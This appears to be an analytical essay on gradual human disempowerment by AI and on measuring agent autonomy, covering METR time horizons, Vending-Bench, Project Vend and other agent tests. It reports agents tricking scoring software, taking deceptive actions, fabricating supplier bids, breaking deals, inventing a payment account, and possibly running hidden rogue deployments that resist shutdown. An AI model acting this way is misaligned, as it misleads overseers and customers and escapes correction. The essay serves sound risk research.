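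No system in this account has to rebel or make a secret plan. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many systems together, and allows their competence to vary. But the systems would have to be good enough to replace most workers and decision-makers, which is a demanding condition. If Lee is right that the last 1% of physical work will need people everywhere for decades, institutions will need people for that long too.

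However, being needed does not guarantee much influence. Medieval lords depended on their peasants but rarely consulted them. A worker with an earpiece, whom anyone could replace after a morning's training, would be in a weak position even if the machines needed such workers as a group. Some governments have also continued to serve people whose labour they needed less. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Governments tend to serve the people they need, but not reliably, so if people were no longer needed, disempowerment would become more likely but not certain.

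### Who would own the machines

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that the economic part of the case does not show that all humans would lose power. If neither people nor AI systems earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can produce more copies until those wages barely cover the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. People with money would also decide which culture sells. Davidson expects power to become extremely concentrated among a small number of people, which he considers a serious but different danger.

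One reply is that ownership depends on somebody enforcing it. In *Dos Capital*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Yudkowsky compares relying on property rights against a superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka adds that property has not survived past changes of this size. Yudkowsky's comparison assumes AI systems that do not care about human law, so it does not show that people could lose their property to obedient ones. A more modest version of the reply applies even to obedient systems. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but someone who lives entirely on dividends has nothing to fall back on if the state stops protecting that income.

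David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that owners keep their power even when they keep their property. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he says the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but largely missed out on the new wealth, and that kings who once owned everything became figureheads. The kings are a poor example of a gradual process, since Parliament fought Charles I and had him beheaded, and James II lost his throne to an invasion. The aristocrats fit better, but most of them stayed rich. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, uses the same example to argue that a peaceful decline in relative power need not be bad.

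### Whether obedient systems could disempower everyone

Davidson thinks the argument holds for all of humanity only if AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their users or developers did not intend. If the systems are aligned, he does not see how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies would lose power. There are only dozens of such people, they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and they could make a deal with one another. He guesses that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

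The danger depends largely on whom the systems obey. An AI that serves the US government as an institution might resist a president who tried to change its course, while an AI that serves the president personally would threaten everyone else. Even an AI that faithfully serves one person can harm others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested this in a simulation with an assistant, the person it helped and a bystander. When the assistant could intervene directly and was set to infer and pursue its user's goal, the bystander lost power in 96% of the generated settings, compared with 27% when the assistant instead tried to maximise its user's power to act. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. The simulation had no laws or markets. Its user did not lose out, so the result is better evidence for Davidson's fear of concentrated power than for the claim that everyone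 would be disempowered.

Another difficulty is that people may not want to hear the truth. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": an AI that satisfies people's preferences will not make them any wiser. Someone might want to avoid a catastrophe but also to keep a cherished belief that gets in the way, and an obedient AI could help them keep the belief. Developers could train AI systems to challenge their users, but then the developers would be choosing which preferences count.

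Davidson also tried to build the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling systems that don't seek power but are not quite loyal. To compete, owners have to use systems that spend more than 99% of the resources on worthless projects and give them back a little. People adopt ideologies that excuse this, and holdouts control less and less of the economy. Leaders fail to stop it because there are hundreds of them, they don't expect to die from it, and no country will let another inspect its AI closely enough to verify a promise. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still thought such large changes in culture unlikely, because culture often changes when an older generation dies, and he assumes that people in this future would not be dying off.

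The scenario involves some misalignment, but much less than the usual story of an AI takeover. This seems to be the best version of the argument. The scenario requires systems that are reliable enough to use everywhere but slightly wrong in ways that are hard to check, which fairly describes much existing software.

### Resistance and dependence

A slow process gives people time to object. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenario, society slides toward disaster without serious opposition, although people have often organised against technologies and redirected them. He thinks that the expectation of powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the AI arrives, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. Davidson similarly expects people to understand the danger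 much better once the process begins, and to have powerful AI to help them deal with it.

Jedlička is right that the original account includes too little about conflict. But strikes and refusals work best while employers and governments still need people. If workers resist early, they may keep enough influence to set the terms, but if most of them wait until they have lost their jobs, they will have given up their strongest means of resisting. Nobody knows which is more likely, and it may differ by country.

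People could also lose the ability to take back decisions they had handed to AI. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that always acts in humanity's interest. It makes better choices than people do, so they ask it what to eat, whom to marry and how to vote, and their own judgement deteriorates from lack of use. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for somebody who can't, with the whole human race as the ward. Krook believes nothing could compensate people for losing control of their lives. Davidson thinks refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since humans are selfish and often incompetent. Krook and Davidson could disagree about whether to avoid such a future even if they agreed on every fact about it.

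Evidence that people are losing control to AI has to distinguish harmful reliance from ordinary deference. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, separates deference alone from cases in which a person ends up with a distorted picture of reality or with judgements and actions that do not reflect their own values. A patient who follows a sound medical recommendation has deferred without losing anything. The study also explains how the harmful cases could add up. People who work with AI may outcompete those who work alone if they get more done, even when their work no longer reflects their values. Sienicki and Sienicki count handing over decisions as permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. Deskilling could leave people without any such way even while they still ran every power station.

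Loss of control can therefore come well before machines can do without people. Full economic displacement, however, requires almost as much physical independence as physical replacement does, because production without human labour would have to include making and repairing the machines themselves. The machines would also have to be cheaper than human workers, whereas machines that had outlived humanity would have no human workers to compete with.

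| Kind of displacement | Agency the machines need | Physical independence | Human cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic displacement | Enough to do practically all paid work; owners can supply the goals | Nearly complete, since machines must also build and repair machines | Owners and governments must allow it, but nobody has to work |
| Passive loss of control | Enough that people or institutions prefer AI decisions to their own; no shared plan or goals of their own | None for handing over decisions; a great deal if institutions are to stop needing people | People must keep delegating and fail to take decisions back |
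| Active loss of control | Long-term planning, evasion of oversight and pursuit of something people oppose | Little at first, if people keep working | Labour from perhaps tens of millions of people at present, obtained by pay, deception or force |
| Physical replacement | Enough to run and adapt the whole supply chain without instructions | Complete | None at the end, though people may build most of the machinery beforehand |

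## Tests of how long AI agents can work alone

Economic displacement and active loss of control would both require AI agents that can finish long tasks with nobody correcting them. METR, where Cotra works, measures progress toward this by giving agents tasks that it has also timed people doing. In 2019, the best model could complete tasks that take a person about two seconds. By spring 2026, the figure was at least 16 hours.

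METR calls such a figure a *time horizon*. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, although the name suggests how long an agent can run unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would, and an agent with a short horizon can still run for hours without achieving anything.

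### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues put together 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the script from four files. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a fault in the input files for a simulation of molecules. A task of just under an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing share-trading strategies run 30 times faster.

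The researchers then had skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience attempt the tasks. Their 800 or so attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they relied on estimates.

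Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, inside a program that turns a model into an agent. Other software scored the results, and an attempt counted as a success if it reached a threshold based on human performance.

Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve to this decline for each model:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task and *t* is the length of the task. Fitting the curve to the model's results gives *h* and *β*. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes one half, large positive numbers become probabilities near 1, and large negative numbers become probabilities near 0. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.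 With natural logarithms, an *h* of 16 hours and a *β* of 0.86, the curve gives an 80% chance of completing a task of 3.2 hours, 50% at 16 hours and 20% at 80 hours.

Finally, the researchers plotted the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals makes a straight line on this scale, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time.

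The method tests only part of autonomy. Nobody helps the agent during a task, but the task comes with clear instructions and a definite end. A long horizon is therefore good evidence that an agent needs little correction on such tasks, but weaker evidence that it could decide what work to do, and it provides no evidence about upkeep.

### The results so far

The figures for GPT-2 come from Kwa and colleagues. Those for GPT-3.5 through Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) by Timothy B. Lee, who debated Cotra. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. METR's confidence intervals are in brackets.

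| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

The horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate. METR estimates about three hours for Mythos Preview, although Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives METR's figure as four.

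The intervals at the bottom of the table are very wide. Lee reports that David Rein of METR wrote of the result for Claude Opus 4.6, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR had little data to set an upper limit on the estimate.

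### Why the doubling times differ

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, it estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Later estimates from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, are close to four months. In one year, a horizon grows about 3.4-fold if it doubles every 207 days, eightfold if it doubles every four months, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

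The estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods. Kwa and colleagues already suspected that progress had sped up, because o3, the best model they tested, lay well above the long-run line. On their own tasks, the models of 2024 gave a doubling time of 143 days. But they had only seven leading models for 2024 and 2025, and over so short a period one unusually good model can change the slope of the line a lot.

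The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. For the period since 2024, METR's old task set gives 109 days and its new one gives 89. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new set, partly because some of the others were no longer available. The choice mattered even more when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. They got a doubling time of about 70 days, but the task lengths were engineers' estimates, which were furthest below the actual times for the easiest problems. This made the older, weaker models look worse than they were and so exaggerated the later improvement.

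A doubling of the time horizon may also not be equally hard everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes and o1 had one of 40 minutes, so most of the progress between them was within this easier range. That makes the trend since 2024 look somewhat faster than it was. It does not explain the rise from 3 hours to 12 between August 2025 and February 2026, because those horizons are well above 30 minutes.

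Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people seem to have little effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for METR often having only a few people's times for a task, or none. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, and they rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis took account of people's failed attempts. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. That would make its long tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and the horizons of recent models would be too low.

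The newest results still fit the faster trend better. On the seven-month trend, o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 would have grown to about six hours a year later, but even the low end of the interval for Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours. This comparison mixes two sets of tasks, and o3 was already ahead of the seven-month trend. Still, a doubling time near four months fits the last two years much better than one of seven months, though that pace may not continue.

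### Trouble with long tasks

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its current set take a person 16 hours or longer, so the method cannot distinguish well between a model with a horizon of 20 hours and one with a horizon of 100. Most of the tasks behind the original results took people 8 hours or less, according to a February progress report (METR, 2026). Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because a person has to spend days on each attempt.

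Cheating adds to the uncertainty. An agent may make the scoring software record a success without doing the work. METR searches for such attempts, and people review the suspicious ones, but the estimated horizon still depends on how cheating is counted. It is lower if cheating counts as failure than if it counts as success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the estimate is 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the method.

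Whether cheating should count as failure depends on what one wants to know. It should when the question is economic displacement, because an employer who asked for working software has no use for an agent that tampers with the tests. Someone worried about loss of control may care more about how well the agent gets around obstacles that people put there. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have done so. METR knew of no agents that took egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

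On 20 November, METR published its latest evaluations in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. They reportedly designed no new AI evaluations that METR's staff found useful, and they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

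### Whose sixteen hours?

The people METR timed were competent but came to each task with no background, whereas most employees know the systems they work on. Kwa and colleagues examined this difference using a small set of real tasks from METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held generally, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to roughly one to three hours of an experienced employee's work.

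The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are scored automatically, mistakes rarely have serious consequences, and the agent doesn't have to deal with anyone else. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark is therefore almost no help in predicting whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. He also objects that METR took its human times from a small and biased sample of people. Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. So Witkin is right that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do 16 hours of somebody's job. His objection gives less reason to doubt the growth, though even the messier half of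 METR's tasks was fairly tidy.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Economic displacement would require AI to do practically all paid work, so its date would depend on the shortest of these horizons, whereas METR's headline figure is for a field where AI systems are strong.

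OpenAI has begun to measure its agents on research tasks that its staff need done. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that between March and October the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could manage at a success rate of about 23% more than doubled in seven months.

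Naam uses data of this kind to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading. He calculates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict.

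Both descriptions of OpenAI's agents can be true if the agents are improving quickly at sometimes completing long tasks but slowly at reliably completing short ones. On METR's tasks, the two abilities improved at almost the same rate, with the 80% horizon doubling every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. If reliability is improving more slowly in real work, the 50% trend is a poor guide to when an employer could stop checking the results. However, Naam's comparison of growth rates covers only four months at one company.

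Active loss of control depends partly on skills that a time horizon in software measures only indirectly, such as strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. According to METR's progress report, agents were much weaker at these skills than at software projects, where they could complete work that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to verify. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or made it withstand a serious effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

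### From half the time to nearly always

Few employers would keep an accountant whose accounts were right half the time. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into a horizon at any other success rate. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time, however much of the task it has already done. Statisticians call the risk of failing at a given moment the *hazard*, so this is a constant-hazard model. Success then declines as a radioactive substance decays. If T50 is the 50% horizon, the agent completes half of the tasks of length T50, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long:

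p = 2^(−t / T50)

Solving for *t* gives the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability *p*:

t = T50 × log2(1/p)

The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon (log2(1/0.8) = 0.32), and the 99% horizon about one sixty-ninth (log2(1/0.99) = 0.0145). An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes.

The measured 80% horizons are shorter than this. Kwa and colleagues found them to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18. For Mythos Preview, an 80% horizon of 3 hours and a 50% horizon of 16 hours give a ratio of 0.19, while Naam's 80% figure of 4 hours gives 0.25. Because the 16 hours was a minimum, the true ratio could be lower.

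The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an AI. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the same hazard, nearly all of them would have shown mixed results. Combining tasks that have different constant hazards always gives a ratio below 0.32, because the hard tasks lower the success rate even at short lengths, while the easy ones keep it up at long lengths.

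A firm that knows which tasks its agent always completes can hand those over entirely, even if the agent's overall time horizon is short. Rerunning the agent on tasks it always fails wastes money. AI systems would have to do both kinds of task to displace humans economically.

Ord's assumption that a mistake is fatal is also becoming less accurate. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed attempts and found that in 12 of 31, a GPT-4 model from 2023 had kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later o1 did so in only 2 of 32, although it gave up too early in 16, twice as many as GPT-4. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can have a long horizon even if it makes many of them.

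METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The formula is therefore least tested at very high success rates, where it would be most useful.

### A working year

Suppose an agent must do a year's work, 2,000 hours, as a single task. For it to succeed half the time, its 50% horizon must grow from 16 hours to 2,000, a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. That would take 28 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 49 months if it doubles every seven.

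If the agent must succeed 99% of the time, it needs a 50% horizon of 2,000 / 0.0145, or about 138,000 hours (69 working years), by Ord's formula. Reaching that from 16 hours would take about 13 doublings, or 52 months on the faster trend and 92 on the slower one. The stricter requirement adds two years to the first figure and about three and a half to the second.

| Required success on a 2,000-hour task | 50% horizon needed | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
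|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 hours | 7 | 28 months | 49 months |
| 80% | 6,200 hours | 8.6 | 34 months | 60 months |
| 99% | 138,000 hours | 13 | 52 months | 92 months |

This is an illustration of how the reliability requirement moves the date, and it would make a poor forecast. It depends on at least six assumptions:

1. The starting point is 16 hours. If the horizon of Mythos Preview was really 8.5 hours, the calculation needs about one more doubling. If it was 55 hours, it needs almost two fewer.
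2. The doubling time stays the same for years. Kwa and colleagues thought that automating AI research could shorten it and that limits on computing power could lengthen it.
3. The hazard is constant, even for tasks far longer than any METR has tried. If METR's logistic curve applied instead, with an 80% horizon one fifth of the 50% horizon, success at 99% would require a 50% horizon of about 415,000 hours, which would take 59 or 103 months.
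4. Results on tidy software tasks carry over to the job in question.
5. The 2,000 hours are those of a newcomer. If they are the hours of somebody who knows the job well, the ratio of 5 to 18 between contractors and maintainers adds between two and four doublings.
6. A fatal mistake anywhere spoils the whole year's work.

There is already some evidence against the second assumption. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes a METR investigation which found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Naam notes that among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon about doubled with each extra five points on a similar index. If that relation holds, faster growth in scores means a shorter doubling time. But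 he also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, and spending can't keep rising at this rate indefinitely.

The sixth assumption probably matters most. In Ord's model, one 2,000-hour task is exactly as hard as a thousand two-hour tasks that must all succeed. METR would not call the second case a long task, because separate workers could do the pieces in parallel. Most jobs are somewhere in between. If somebody checks each two-hour piece and fixes the ten or so that fail in a year, the agent needs a 99% success rate only on two-hour tasks. That requires a 50% horizon of 138 hours, which is just over 3 doublings away and would take 12 or 22 months to reach.

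Most of the delay in the strictest case comes from removing the person who catches the mistakes. Full economic displacement would remove that person, but other AI systems could check the work wherever it is easy to tell good work from bad. AI systems also wouldn't need a 99% success rate on every task, because people don't have one. Skilled professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks of a minute or longer for which Kwa and colleagues collected human completion times.

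An AI system working against people might have a harder task. If its developers would shut it down after one visible mistake, it would need to carry out its whole plan reliably, with nobody to check each step. It could make more mistakes without being shut down if they looked like ordinary faults.

Every date in the table falls within the ten years that Cotra allows for self-sufficient AI. The dates are weak evidence against Lee, though, because METR's tasks involve only computers and his doubts are mostly about physical work in mines, on cables and in crawl spaces.

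## Tests on open-ended jobs

METR gives its agents clear instructions and tasks with a definite end. A shopkeeper works without either, so she has to decide for herself what to do each day, remember what she promised to whom, and notice when a plan is failing. AI systems would have to do all this without help before they could take over practically all paid work, and an AI pursuing a long plan against people would need much the same abilities.

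### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested whether language models could run a simulated vending machine. The two founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders stock by email and sets prices, while a second agent does the simulated physical work, such as moving goods from storage into the machine. Each step is easy, but keeping this up for months of simulated time is hard. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the score is the value of the agent's cash and unsold stock at the end. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history (roughly 20,000 words), so it also has a notepad and two databases.

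For a human baseline, one person who was new to the task worked on it for five hours. Each model had five runs.

| Operator | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one attempt) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The best model, Sonnet, earned far more than the person on average, but in at least one run it sold nothing. In its shortest run, Sonnet ordered goods and, on the morning they were due, told the second agent to restock the machine. The restocking failed because the goods had not arrived yet. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but Sonnet wrote to an executive team that did not exist and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, which still held more than $470, it reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

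Sonnet did not learn here, in Chai and Railton's sense. It noticed that something was wrong, but it kept its mistaken belief about the delivery and changed its mind about the whole business. Most of the other failures began with the same mistake about deliveries.

A bigger memory would probably not have helped. On average, Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after its memory filled up, and across nine models the two dates were hardly correlated. GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it a larger memory.

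Andon Labs has since made the test harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year in which suppliers may try to exploit the agent, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs. Gemini 3, an early leader, made $5,478, and Claude Opus 4.6 later made $8,017, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

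Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, and Opus 5 made 18% of that. But this figure is calculated, and no person has been shown to earn that much. The one person who tried the original version made less than half as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models may well do better than an ordinary newcomer but still make far less than is possible in the simulation.

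The rising scores also partly reflect conduct that a real business could not get away with. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 made up bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The rival agents appear in a competitive version of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol won that version with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, did much worse than Opus 4.7, although Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes it as better aligned than other recent Claude models. One model is too little evidence that honesty reduces earnings in this simulation, but a model with a higher score clearly wouldn't always be a better employee.

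Agents also remain weak at some mechanical parts of running a business. In *AutoVend*, a benchmark published in October 2026, an agent manages a network of vending machines and pays for each restocking visit. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a fixed rule for controlling inventory.

An AI's ability to earn money matters for loss of control as well as for jobs, because an AI running on its own would have to pay for computers. The UK AI Security Institute found that models' success rate in controlled tests of the skills needed for self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but cautioned that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

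### A real shop

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while staff from Andon Labs did the physical work. Nobody ran a second shop for comparison, so the only human baseline was Anthropic's own judgement of what a manager should achieve. By that standard, Anthropic would not have hired Claudius.

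The shop lost money. A customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, which had become popular in the office, for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

Claudius's most revealing failure concerned discounts. It was giving Anthropic employees 25% off when one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. It could follow the argument and had tools for storing the decision, but it didn't stick to it. Each new request for a discount probably triggered the same trained tendency to please, and nothing held that tendency back.

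In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase of *Project Vend*, in which Claudius was upgraded to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Claudius also got software for tracking customers and orders, a proper web browser, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. The business grew to three cities, and few weeks ended in a loss. One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, which keeps employees from repeating others' mistakes.

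Giving Claudius a boss worked less well. A second agent, Seymour Cash, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and had similar blind spots. Shared blind spots would make it harder for AI systems to replace human reviewers by checking one another's work, because a checker helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the worker.

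When an engineer offered to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, for example, both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that an American law of 1958 bans such contracts. People still had to approve purchases, stock the shelves and help the agents when customers tricked them. At the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters tested the system, an agent with $1,000 ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke, according to Futurism.

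In a later, more ambitious test, Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with instructions to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and hired the staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shop had made sales but no profit by August. A month later, a visitor found no customers there, and the shop was still losing money quickly, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Many new shops lose money under human managers too, so the losses are weaker evidence about the agent than the way it handled one of its employees.

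This employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and kept issuing warnings and arranging training. Eventually, Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna found the policy and recommended dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out. Luna could find the policy when told to look, but it lacked the self-monitoring that would lead a manager to check for a rule after several late arrivals.

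### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, collected the projects. The agents received the original briefs and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours.

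When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Many of the failures were basic, such as files that wouldn't open or videos much shorter than the client had asked for.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of about three hours at the time, and METR's curve would give it roughly a one in four chance of completing an 11.5-hour software task. Length alone therefore doesn't explain a score as low as 2.5%. But the index differs from METR's tasks in ways besides being open-ended, since much of the work is visual and a client may reject a whole project because of one bad component. The low score is better evidence that abilities vary between fields than that agents can't manage long projects. The score is also for agents from late 2025, and companies have released much stronger models since.

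### Research questions

Research is among the most open-ended work people do, and AI systems that could do it might speed up their own development. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, devised a test in which an agent tries to answer the main question of a good unpublished paper. The agent can't find the answer online, and the paper's authors are best placed to judge its work because they have spent months on the same question.

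The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments on rented chips. It could search the web, start helper agents and send drafts to AI reviewers.

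The agents did all of the engineering without help. They repaired crashing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every result. Most of the collaborators whom the researchers had surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and much like their own.

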